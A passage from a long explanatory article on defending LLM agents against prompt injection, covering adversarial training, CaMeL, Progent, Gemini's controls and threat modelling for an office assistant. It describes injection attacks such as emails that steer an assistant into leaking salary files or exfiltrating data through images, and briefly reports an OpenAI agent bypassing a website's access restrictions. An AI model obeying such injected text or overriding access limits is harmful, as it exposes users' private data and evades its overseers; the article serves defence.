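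He and his colleagues think the attackers kept repeating themselves. Once an attacker finds that it can deceive the agent by claiming the user's task is finished, it earns rewards by reusing the trick on task after task. Both attackers had measures to encourage variety, but these depended on wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one trick very well but remain vulnerable to others.

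PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful attack misled the agent, and a program sorts the descriptions into recurring techniques. Another language model then gives a new attack a score *E*, from 0 to 1, for how fully the known techniques explain it. The attacker earns an extra reward of 1 − *E* only if the attack succeeds, so a reworded copy of an old attack earns little extra reward.

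Adaptive attackers succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks after the model was trained with PIPETTE. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, which makes them a demanding test. But the adaptive attackers used a language model with only 4 billion weights, and a stronger one might do better. The researchers also have not compared the ratings of *E* with human judgement.

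Training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, which the success rate of attacks doesn't measure. One method cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to about 16%. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training, so this loss isn't inevitable.

OpenAI's training with GPT-Red raises the same question about variety on a much larger scale. Self-play against a varied group of models should have discouraged repetitive attacks, but a test with GPT-Red's own attacks can't show whether the training covered techniques GPT-Red never found.

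### Whether real attackers get fewer tries

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harder to withstand than real attacks. The test attacker practises on the scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each one. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt increases the risk of detection.

This argument is reasonable in the salary case. The stranger doesn't know what the manager will ask her assistant, which tools it has or what else is in her inbox. If he sends her 200 strange invoices, she or the mail filter will probably notice. An attacker who has to guess all this and can send only one or two emails is likely to do worse than Shade did.

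The argument is weaker for a product that millions of people use, because an attacker can practise using his own account. The developer might notice his experiments, but the manager's company has no way to see them. He won't reproduce the manager's situation exactly, but Gray Swan's results suggest that some attacks work in many situations with little adjustment.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If an attack succeeds 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, the attacker can expect an average of 20 successes, even if the attempts aren't independent. Each user faces only one attempt, and about 9,980 of them may never know that anything happened.

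The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks. A practised attacker will send his best one, which may succeed far more often. Lowering the average is still valuable, because it makes finding a good attack slow and difficult and stops people who copy an old one from the internet. But a low average is a poor guide to what happens once somebody has found an attack that works on a popular product.

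### What an independent test would need

A more convincing test would let people and programs attack the exact version of the product that customers use, with its detectors running. The attackers should know how the defences work and keep going until further attempts stop finding new weaknesses. Otherwise, the rate of successful attacks may be low only because the tester stopped early.

Somebody other than the developer should choose the scenarios and decide what to publish. Many scenarios should involve open-ended requests such as "do what Anna asks", since those were the most vulnerable in AutoDojo. The results should include both the number of scenarios the attackers broke and the share of attempts that succeeded, and should count harmful actions even when the agent admits them. Help Net Security suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested and how often the protected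 agent still finished its job.

The test would also need about 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios, with no successful attacks, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is vulnerable. Even then, the result would apply only to the attackers who took part.

Gray Swan's competition comes closest so far, since hundreds of outsiders attacked models whose names they didn't know. But AI companies helped sponsor it and design the scenarios, and it tested models in prepared conversations rather than complete products. Gray Swan intends to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, which would help because results go out of date quickly and a newer model isn't always harder to deceive. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had released earlier.

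## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

Even the best test results leave some chance that a stranger's email will deceive the model. Some security engineers assume that one eventually will, so they design the rest of the system so that a deceived model can do little harm. They rely on deterministic controls, enforced by ordinary code outside the model.

David C advises developers to estimate the possible impact of an injection by considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. If the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after adding safeguards, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

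Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn the idea into a design rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action, even if it fully deceives the model. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, and recommend building agents for a limited range of tasks.

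A model's opacity matters less when code limits what it can do, because a reviewer can read and understand a few lines that block mail to unknown addresses.

### The original confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The incident involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had Tymshare's permission to write files in its own directory, where it recorded statistics in a file. The same directory held the billing records.

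Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in the file's directory, so the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records with its output.

Checking file names would not have been a good solution, because customers had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories and somebody would have had to update a list of forbidden names whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used its own permission for the statistics and was supposed to use the customer's permission for the output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to use.

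Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and give permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he couldn't give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

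The office assistant has a similar problem, since it uses the manager's authority while reading the stranger's text. But Tymshare's programmers could find each place where the compiler opened a file and specify the right authority there. A language model has no such place because it produces each tool call from the whole prompt, and nothing in the call shows whether the manager's sentence or the stranger's led to it. This is why David C calls language models inherently confusable.

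Capabilities can still help outside the model. When the manager asks for a summary of her new mail, the application could give the assistant access to only those messages, and only for that task, instead of to her whole account. The assistant then could not open the salary file even if the stranger completely deceived it.

### Simple rules about combining powers

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, after a manager's assistant reads an email from a stranger, it can't open the staff files or send mail as the manager, because the stranger can't. It may still show the manager a summary, since the stranger is able to write to her.

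The idea is older than language models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare such defences with a model of data integrity that Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads unreliable data drops to that data's integrity level and can no longer change anything at a higher level.

Strictly applied, the privilege rule would keep the stranger's message out of any prompt that contains the manager's other mail, because the stranger has no right to read that mail. The assistant would have to summarise each message separately, and ordinary code would combine the summaries.

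Willison (2025) offers a rule that is easier to apply in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Any web request can carry data out, so more tools meet the third condition than people tend to realize. According to Willison, vendors have fixed almost all the disclosed attacks by blocking the route through which data could leave.

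Those fixes don't protect people who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages this. Willison cites a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three powers by itself. It could read public reports that anyone can file, access private code and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise. Meta presents this as a rule to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

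The table applies the rules to the office assistant. Willison's and Meta's rules each leave the company a choice of which power to remove.

| Rule | What the assistant may not do | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges drop to the writer's | Open staff files or send mail after reading the stranger's email | Any action based on outside mail |
| Remove untrusted content | Read mail from strangers | Summaries of mail from new suppliers and customers |
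| Remove private data | Open the staff files or the rest of her mailbox | Most of the assistant's usefulness |
| Remove the way out | Write to outside addresses or open outside links without her approval | Automatic replies |

For most managers, automatic replies would probably be the easiest feature to give up. Meta's version of this option lets an email assistant write freely to trusted recipients but requires the user to check any other draft. An agent may also give up different abilities at different points in a session. For example, it could research on the web, then permanently lose its connection to the outside before opening the company's files.

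The two rules differ over the false invoice. An agent can pay it without leaking private data, so Willison's rule, which is about theft, doesn't cover it. Meta's rule does, because a bank account is a sensitive system and a payment changes something. But Meta allows an agent with no private data to browse the web and fill in forms unsupervised, and an injection could make that agent post spam, which Meta says its rule doesn't address.

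### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

These rules remove whole powers from the assistant. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which researchers at Google and ETH Zürich published in 2025, checks individual actions instead. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The application stores the second model's answers in variables, which the planner can pass from one tool to another without reading them.

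Suppose the manager asks for a summary of her new mail. The planner receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the new messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. The stranger's email reaches only the quarantined model. The email could spoil the summary, but the program has no step that opens the staff files or sends mail, and it can't add one.

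Willison's original scheme would protect her equally well here. It is weaker when the task itself moves data. Suppose she says, "Send the auditors the salary file. Their address is in this morning's email." The planner writes a program with four steps:

1. Fetch this morning's email about the audit.
2. Have the quarantined model find the address in it.
3. Open the salary file.
4. Send the file to that address.

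If the stranger wrote that email, the second step returns his address. Under the 2023 scheme, the fourth step would then send him the salaries, even though the plan is exactly what the manager asked for. CaMeL's designers pointed out this flaw, and Willison agreed.

CaMeL prevents this by running the program in its own interpreter, which attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it. Following labels through a computation in this way is called information-flow control. In its usual form, when a program computes a value *c* from *a* and *b*, the new label is

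sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

A value made from two others has every source that either of them had, and only people allowed to read both may read it. A summary that draws on a salary file therefore keeps the file's restrictions however the model words it, which solves a problem that leak prevention software has with copied text.

Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. In this case the address comes from an outside email, and only the personnel department may read the salaries. If the address isn't one the company already trusts, the interpreter refuses to send the file or asks the manager first. No model takes part in this check, so the stranger can't use persuasive text to change the result.

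Reading is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the manager's own computer. The company that supplies the planner then never receives her mail.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% without the defence, and that no injection of the kinds it covers succeeded. The defence nearly tripled token use. That is a modest increase for an assistant that handles salaries, although AgentDojo's tasks suit CaMeL unusually well.

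CaMeL's designers also found leaks in their own system. Whether an action happens can reveal a secret, even if the action carries no protected data. For example, if a program writes to a supplier only when the salary total is below a certain amount, the supplier learns something about salaries from an ordinary message. The designers demonstrated two leaks of this kind, one of which used an error the attacker caused deliberately. Such leaks usually reveal much less than an emailed file.

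### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Tramèr and two other designers of CaMeL, describe six ways to build an agent that resists prompt injection. They cite CaMeL as an example of one of these, "code then execute".

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
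| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text only through variables | Change the contents of the variables |
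| Code then execute | The planner writes a program and ordinary code runs it | Change values in the program, subject to any policy check |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that the message started |

Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If it reads all the files in one prompt, instructions in a malicious file could lead it to collect other files and send them elsewhere. If a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, the most an attacker can do is get a malicious file treated as an invoice, which they could have done anyway by submitting a fake one.

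Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would make an email and calendar assistant only a little less useful, because the user's instructions usually determine its actions. But a fixed plan doesn't control what the actions contain. If the manager asks for a reply to the stranger, his email could make the assistant search for sensitive information and hide it in the draft in invisible characters. Even if she read the draft carefully before approving it, she could send him the data without noticing.

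Stricter patterns can also make an agent less useful. For example, a programming agent could be allowed to see outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, produced by a quarantined model, with each name limited to 30 characters. This would probably block an injection, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because they don't expect any single one to protect against every threat.

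### Progent and an attack designed to defeat it

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between an existing agent and its tools, so developers don't have to do the extensive work of rebuilding the agent around a separate planner. The check uses a policy, which is a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. For example, a rule might let the agent send chat messages, but only to Alice. Ordinary code compares every call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

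Different tasks need different rules, so Progent has a language model draft a policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An injection might deceive this model too, so a program called an SMT solver, which tests logical statements, compares the old policy with the new one. The change takes effect automatically unless the new policy would allow something the old one didn't, in which case somebody has to approve it.

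In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent is only allowed to search for her email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the chat program Slack, so the agent needs approval to read those emails and post the summary. One of them contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Even if this email deceives the model that writes the rules, the agent would need further approval to send mail, which the approver can refuse.

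Progent reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On the ASB benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every addition was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed each one, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

Many detectors and trained models had also looked safe against fixed attacks. Shi and colleagues tested some adaptive attacks too, and Narisetty and colleagues report that these succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues then ran an independent test, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran everything three times on a sample of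 AgentDojo's tasks.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, mail and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the injection sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it. The mail and calendar tasks didn't test Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. The paper isn't peer-reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind.

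The loss of usefulness is a stronger objection. Progent cut the share of completed tasks by two-fifths and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. A better model would probably write better rules, since Shi and colleagues found no such loss with GPT-4o.

Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports no successful attacks on Progent with hand-written rules and Claude Haiku 4.5. But in Ma and colleagues' tests, that model resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks by itself, so the rules may have contributed little to the result.

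Narisetty and colleagues still want to test an attack that uses only calls the policy allows. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to look up a payment date in her mail and reply to the stranger. The policy has to let the assistant read her mail and write to him. His email could then make it add something confidential to the reply. Progent would allow the reply because the tool and recipient are both permitted and it doesn't track where the text of the message came from. CaMeL's labels could stop this, but a company would have to rebuild its agent to use them.

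### Wrong policies and false answers

A deterministic control enforces a rule reliably even when the rule is bad. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted payees on 20 banking cases. The list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The two models tested had resisted every attack without the list, so it prevented no thefts in these cases.

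Other mistakes make a system too permissive. FIDES, another information-flow control system, treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. Most such systems also trust whatever the user types, so a manager who pastes a stranger's text into her request gives that text her own authority. In the ASB tests, most of Progent's failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell them apart.

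Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users will manage this, since he still finds Amazon's system of access permissions confusing after two decades of involvement in security. In a company, the security staff could write policies for everyone, but they would have to know which outside addresses each department deals with.

Even a perfect policy can't prevent an injection from producing a false answer. Suppose the stranger's email makes the assistant report that a supplier has a new bank account. The assistant wrote the summary it was asked for and took no forbidden action. The manager may then pay the stranger herself. CaMeL's designers say they don't try to prevent this, and neither Progent nor Meta's rule covers it.

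The company can reduce this risk by having the summary name the sender of each claim and link to the original message. The manager can then see that the news about the bank account didn't come from the supplier. She still has to look, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people ignore such information when it becomes tedious to check.

### Plans that depend on what the assistant reads

CaMeL works best when the planner can decide every step before the system reads any email, and most tests make this easy. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. A system that failed all six would score only about six percentage points lower.

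*DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL failed all six. *DRIFT* presents a competing system, but this result is expected given CaMeL's design.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. The tasks take about seven steps on average and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Progent also did much worse than it did on AgentDojo, because accurate rules are hard to write for an agent with more than 30 tools. Two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, treated the helpful instructions as attacks, which brought task completion close to zero.

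CaMeL's 77% is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle open-ended work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues may still be right about email assistants, since many office requests can be planned in advance. An assistant can plan ahead when a manager asks for a summary or wants her colleagues to know that she is on holiday, but not when she says "do what Anna asks in her email", because what it should do then depends on the email's contents.

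Some requests fall in between. If she says, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", the planner can write a program with a condition. A false email could create a false meeting but couldn't send the salary file. Narisetty and colleagues still count this kind of request as an unsolved problem, because a stranger's text triggers an action. The possible harm depends on the action. Miggo's attack on Gemini leaked data through a calendar event, so the program should also control what the event contains and who can see it.

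### Approval fatigue

When a plan depends on outside text, most of these designs ask the user to approve the action. People who receive many such requests develop approval fatigue and start agreeing without reading them, as many of Claude Code's users seem to have done. Caution helps, but even careful people make mistakes. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

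How easily a user can check a request also depends on the interface. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that checking a draft is fairly easy on a desktop computer but could be much harder through a voice assistant.

Asking for approval less often should help. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed policy changes needed approval, because the solver handled the rest. A system can also leave some decisions to fixed rules. For example, if the manager would never have a good reason to send the whole salary file to an address that first appeared in an email that morning, the assistant should refuse without asking.

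The approval requests that remain should give the user enough information to judge them. "This email contains salaries, and the address comes from a message sent by someone outside the company" gives the user a reason to be suspicious, which is more useful than "Allow the assistant to send this email?" An application can write such a detailed request only if it has tracked where the data came from, so information-flow control is useful even when a person makes the final decision.

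### Gemini's mixture of controls

Large companies combine these ideas with detectors and with training that helps models resist injection. Google explains the protection around its Gemini agent using the example of a user who asks why her $389 electricity bill is so high. Gemini has to read her email, visit the electricity company's website and run code to compare her bills, so it handles private data and untrusted content in the same task.

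| Layer | What it does | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Runs the browser and code in isolated virtual machines | Hardware isolation |
| Input classifiers | Scan web pages, emails and files before the planner receives them | Trained classifiers |
| Model-level checks | Look for signs of injection while Gemini reads | Checks within the model |
| Outbound link rules | Restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send data to | Deterministic rules |
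| Policy Guardian | Inspects commands, scripts and changes to files | Deterministic rules for routine operations, a language model for unclear or risky ones |
| Action Safety Agent | Compares actions on websites and connected tools with the user's request | An AI agent, with the user's confirmation for high-impact actions |
| User takeover | Hands over the browser at sign-in pages | The user |

Google uses "deterministic" only for the link rules and the part of Policy Guardian that handles routine operations. The virtual machines also work the same way whether or not Gemini has been deceived, but they contain damage to the computer and don't stop Gemini from misusing the user's email. The remaining layers depend on the judgement of a model or the user. Google says its own attackers tested the layers together before launch, but gives no success rates.

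Policy Guardian sends the difficult cases to a language model, which is the reverse of what David C recommends for serious risks. Google does this because no one can write a complete list of safe commands for an agent that writes its own scripts, and a strict list would block much of the agent's work. The model that judges the commands also considers the user's original request, as the classifier in Claude Code does.

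In the salary case, the link rules should make it much harder to send the figures out through a web address, as ShadowLeak did. They wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing the figures with the manager's mail tool. To prevent that, the Action Safety Agent would have to detect that she had asked only for a summary, and she would then have to refuse the email when Gemini asked her to confirm it. A fixed rule against sending personnel data outside the company wouldn't depend on the agent or the manager, but the company would have to write it, because Google doesn't know which of the company's files list salaries.

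## Analysing the threats to a particular system

A company that wants an office assistant has to work out which controls that assistant needs, and it can't do this from the documents it already has. A data inventory lists the files a company holds, what they contain, how long it keeps them and who may open them. It could have a complete and correct entry for the salary file, naming the three people allowed to read it, but it would not list the stranger's email, because nobody thinks of a query about an invoice as data worth protecting.

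A data protection impact assessment goes further, because it considers how people could be harmed, and it can include prompt injection. But assessors usually start from the personal data and ask who could get at them. Here the assessor also has to start from everyone who can write something the assistant will read. She might still miss the false invoice, since paying it needn't expose any personal data. Both documents remain useful for judging how much harm a leak would do.

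Saul (2026), in *Incident response preparation AI systems*, advises companies to map their data flows from end to end, including the sources from which an application retrieves text. Saul manages the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers with security incidents. A threat analysis adds to this map who can write to each source and what the assistant can do after reading it. It has seven steps:

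1. List every source of text and who can write to it.
2. List every action the assistant can take and every channel through which data can leave.
3. Trace each path from a source to an action.
4. Assume that the model obeys the attacker.
5. Rate the worst result.
6. Place a control on the path.
7. State the risk that remains.

### Sources and actions

Suppose the company wants to give the manager's assistant two new features, notes that it keeps between sessions and the ability to pay invoices.

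Email is the obvious source of hostile text, because anyone can send it. Only employees can save staff files, but these include CVs that job applicants wrote, so the analyst should record who wrote a text as well as who stored it. The assistant's notes may contain sentences copied from a stranger's email, and the manager's own request may include text she pasted from elsewhere. The suppliers of the assistant's tools also write the tool descriptions and error messages that go into the prompt.

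The assistant can send mail, display an answer, save a note and pay an invoice. Displaying an answer counts as an outward channel if the answer can include images, as EchoLeak showed. The analyst should also check what each tool allows beyond its intended use. If the mail tool passes every request to the mail server, the assistant may be able to create a rule that forwards all the manager's future mail.

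### Tracing the paths

The analyst can't follow a path through the model's weights, so she should assume that any text in the prompt can influence any action available in that session. The assistant's five sources and four actions therefore give 20 paths. She can cross one out only if code outside the model blocks it.

Some attack paths span more than one session. An injection could make the assistant open the salary file and save the figures in its notes. In a later session, the assistant could email the figures to a stranger without opening the file again.

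Assuming that the model will obey the attacker is pessimistic, but no test can rule out that it will. The assumption also means the analyst doesn't have to predict the behaviour of the model, which is the one component she can't inspect. She only has to ask what the attacker could do if he controlled the model's tools directly, which is how David C defines the worst case.

Many risk assessments multiply the harm by its likelihood. For prompt injection, the likelihood is mostly guesswork. Suppose the manager receives one serious attack a month. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 2%, but if each has a 20% chance, it is about 93%. The company seldom knows which figure is closer to the truth. A rough guess can help the company decide what to fix first, but the company shouldn't use it to exclude a severe result from the analysis.

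A control is most useful where many paths meet. Everything the assistant emails has to go through the mail tool, so a check there works against the stranger, the job applicant and a dishonest colleague. The table shows the most important paths.

| Source and writer | Action or channel | Worst result | Rating | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, anyone | Send mail | A stranger gets the salary file | Severe | Once a session has used a personnel file, it can send mail only to people allowed to open that file | A permitted recipient passes it on |
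| CV in the staff files, job applicant | Send mail | The applicant gets the salary file | Severe | The same limit on recipients | A permitted recipient passes it on |
| Shared document, any colleague | Send mail | A colleague learns everyone's salary | Serious | The same limit on recipients | A permitted recipient passes it on |
| Email, anyone | Send mail | A stranger gets other confidential mail | Severe | The manager approves the recipients and full text of every message | She approves without reading properly |
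| Email, anyone | Display an answer | An image address carries data to a stranger | Severe | Answers appear as plain text, without images or working links | She copies a harmful address into her browser |
| Email, anyone | Display an answer | The manager believes a false statement | Serious | Each claim names its sender, and staff confirm new bank details by telephone | She acts on other claims without checking |
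| Email, anyone | Save a note | Planted instructions affect later sessions | Severe | Only the manager can save a note | She pastes in planted text |
| Email, anyone | Pay an invoice | The company pays a fraudster | Severe | The assistant only prepares payments to approved suppliers, and two people release them | Both people accept a false invoice |
| Tool description, supplier | Any | The attacker can use every tool | Severe | Staff review each new version, and the other controls still apply | The review misses a hostile change |

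Closing the staff files to the assistant once it has read outside mail wouldn't be enough to protect the salary file. One search of the staff files could return both the CV and the salary file, so the applicant's text and the salaries would enter the prompt together. The limit on recipients works in whatever order the assistant reads the two files.

That limit is inconvenient for the manager, who has to start a new session if she wants the assistant to write to a supplier after looking up a salary. The limit also depends on the control on notes. If the assistant could save its own notes, it could carry the salaries into the new session, where the limit would no longer apply. The analyst should therefore trace the paths again with the controls in place, as an attacker would, and repeat this whenever the company adds a tool or gives the assistant access to another source.

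Someone with the right authority then has to accept the risks in the last column. David C wants risk owners to understand that no product can remove the risk completely. He also warns against suppliers who claim their products "stop" prompt injection, and prefers those who can explain how theirs reduce the risk.

### What the frameworks add

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses NIST received when it asked how to secure AI agents. The most common request, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend existing security frameworks rather than create a separate one. For now, an analyst has to combine several frameworks, and each is most useful for finding rows missing from her table.

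STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a list of six kinds of threat to any software: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. All six apply to the assistant. A stranger can pose as the auditors, alter the assistant's notes, obtain the salaries, make the assistant stop working or use the manager's access rights. The stranger can also deny involvement, which is repudiation, because the server's log records the manager as the sender.

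Analysts usually apply STRIDE to a diagram that shows where data pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. In an ordinary program, code can check the data at that boundary. A language model has no such boundary between the developer's instructions and outside text, so the analyst has to decide where to draw one. The safest choice is to draw it around the whole model and treat all its output as untrusted once it has read outside text.

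In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks to language model applications, with attack scenarios and remedies for each risk. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than it needs, was sixth in the 2025 edition. The new list also covers misinformation and unbounded consumption. The table above does not include unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up costs or exhausts the system.

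The order of the list is a poor guide to one company's priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place although relatively few incidents are on record. The ranking therefore depends heavily on practitioners' judgement about applications in general, so an analyst still has to find out what her own assistant can read and do.

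OWASP's separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, begins with the hijacking of an agent's goal. Other entries cover misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory and messages between agents. These correspond closely to the paths in the table, so the list is useful for checking an assistant with notes and payment tools. OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard in September. The analyst still has to decide which combinations of tools the company can accept.

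MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out, and it includes case studies. This makes it useful for planning tests and for working out what an attacker may have done next. But it can't include techniques that are not yet known, and it doesn't show how much harm a technique would do in a particular company.

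The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still listed in January, sorts attacks by the attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities. It covers attacks on integrity and availability, which an analyst who has thought only about theft will have missed. It also covers poisoning, which the table omits because the company doesn't train the model. The taxonomy describes remedies and their limits in general terms, but it doesn't specify which actions the assistant may take without the manager's approval.

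TS 104 223, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and assign duties to developers, operators and those in charge of the data. ETSI has since published a European Standard on the same subject, EN 304 223. David C's advice on awareness, design, making attacks harder, and monitoring is aligned with TS 104 223. A company can use the requirements to check that somebody is responsible for each job, but it still has to do the threat analysis they call for and decide how much risk to accept.

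### What to test before release

The company can test most of the controls in the table without deceiving the model. A tester replaces the model with a short program that makes the tool calls an attacker would want, such as opening the salary file and then emailing it outside the company. If the mail tool blocks the email, the control works against that sequence of calls, however well an attacker words the injected prompt. The test takes seconds, so the company can repeat it after every update. It also finds simple mistakes, such as a check that covers the "To" line of an email but not the "Bcc" line.

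Testers then have to attack the whole assistant, because some of the remaining controls depend on people or on the model. As in tests of trained resistance, they should use many distinct techniques and revise their attacks after each failure. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. A test that used only known phrases would overstate how well such a filter works.

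The testers should give the assistant ordinary work at the same time and measure how much of it gets done. Some of that work should be open-ended, such as "do what Anna asks in her email". If the manager can no longer finish her pay review, she will probably ask for the controls to be relaxed, and the company should learn this before release. The testers should also place harmful messages among harmless ones on the approval screen and measure how often the manager notices the harmful ones.

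### Logs and failed tool calls

David C recommends logging enough after release to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and its use of tools. He draws particular attention to failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so these failures may reveal it before it succeeds. Suppose the assistant tries to email a personnel file outside the company on three mornings, each time after reading a message from the same sender. The mail tool blocks every attempt, so nothing has leaked, but the security staff have good reason to investigate.

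Failed calls are an imperfect warning of an attack. A model may request a forbidden action because it has misunderstood the manager, so many alerts will have innocent causes. An attacker can also practise on his own account, where his failures won't appear in the target's log.

A log is easier to use if it includes enough detail to explain each action. The comment piece *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, in Infosecurity Magazine, recommends recording which agent acted, who owns it, what it was allowed to do at that moment, why the system permitted the action, and what the agent had read beforehand.

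Code outside the model should write the log, and the assistant shouldn't be able to change it. A deceived assistant may describe its own actions wrongly, so investigators should check its explanation against the records of the mail and file servers.

The company has to keep the logs long enough to be useful. The same comment piece describes an OpenAI agent that got round access restrictions on an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Nobody notified the agency until 10 September, 84 days later. This wasn't a prompt injection, but an organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine. Long retention conflicts with data minimisation, because these logs contain much of the manager's mail. One compromise is to keep the list of tool calls for a year and the full text for a shorter time, and to let only a few people read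 the full text.

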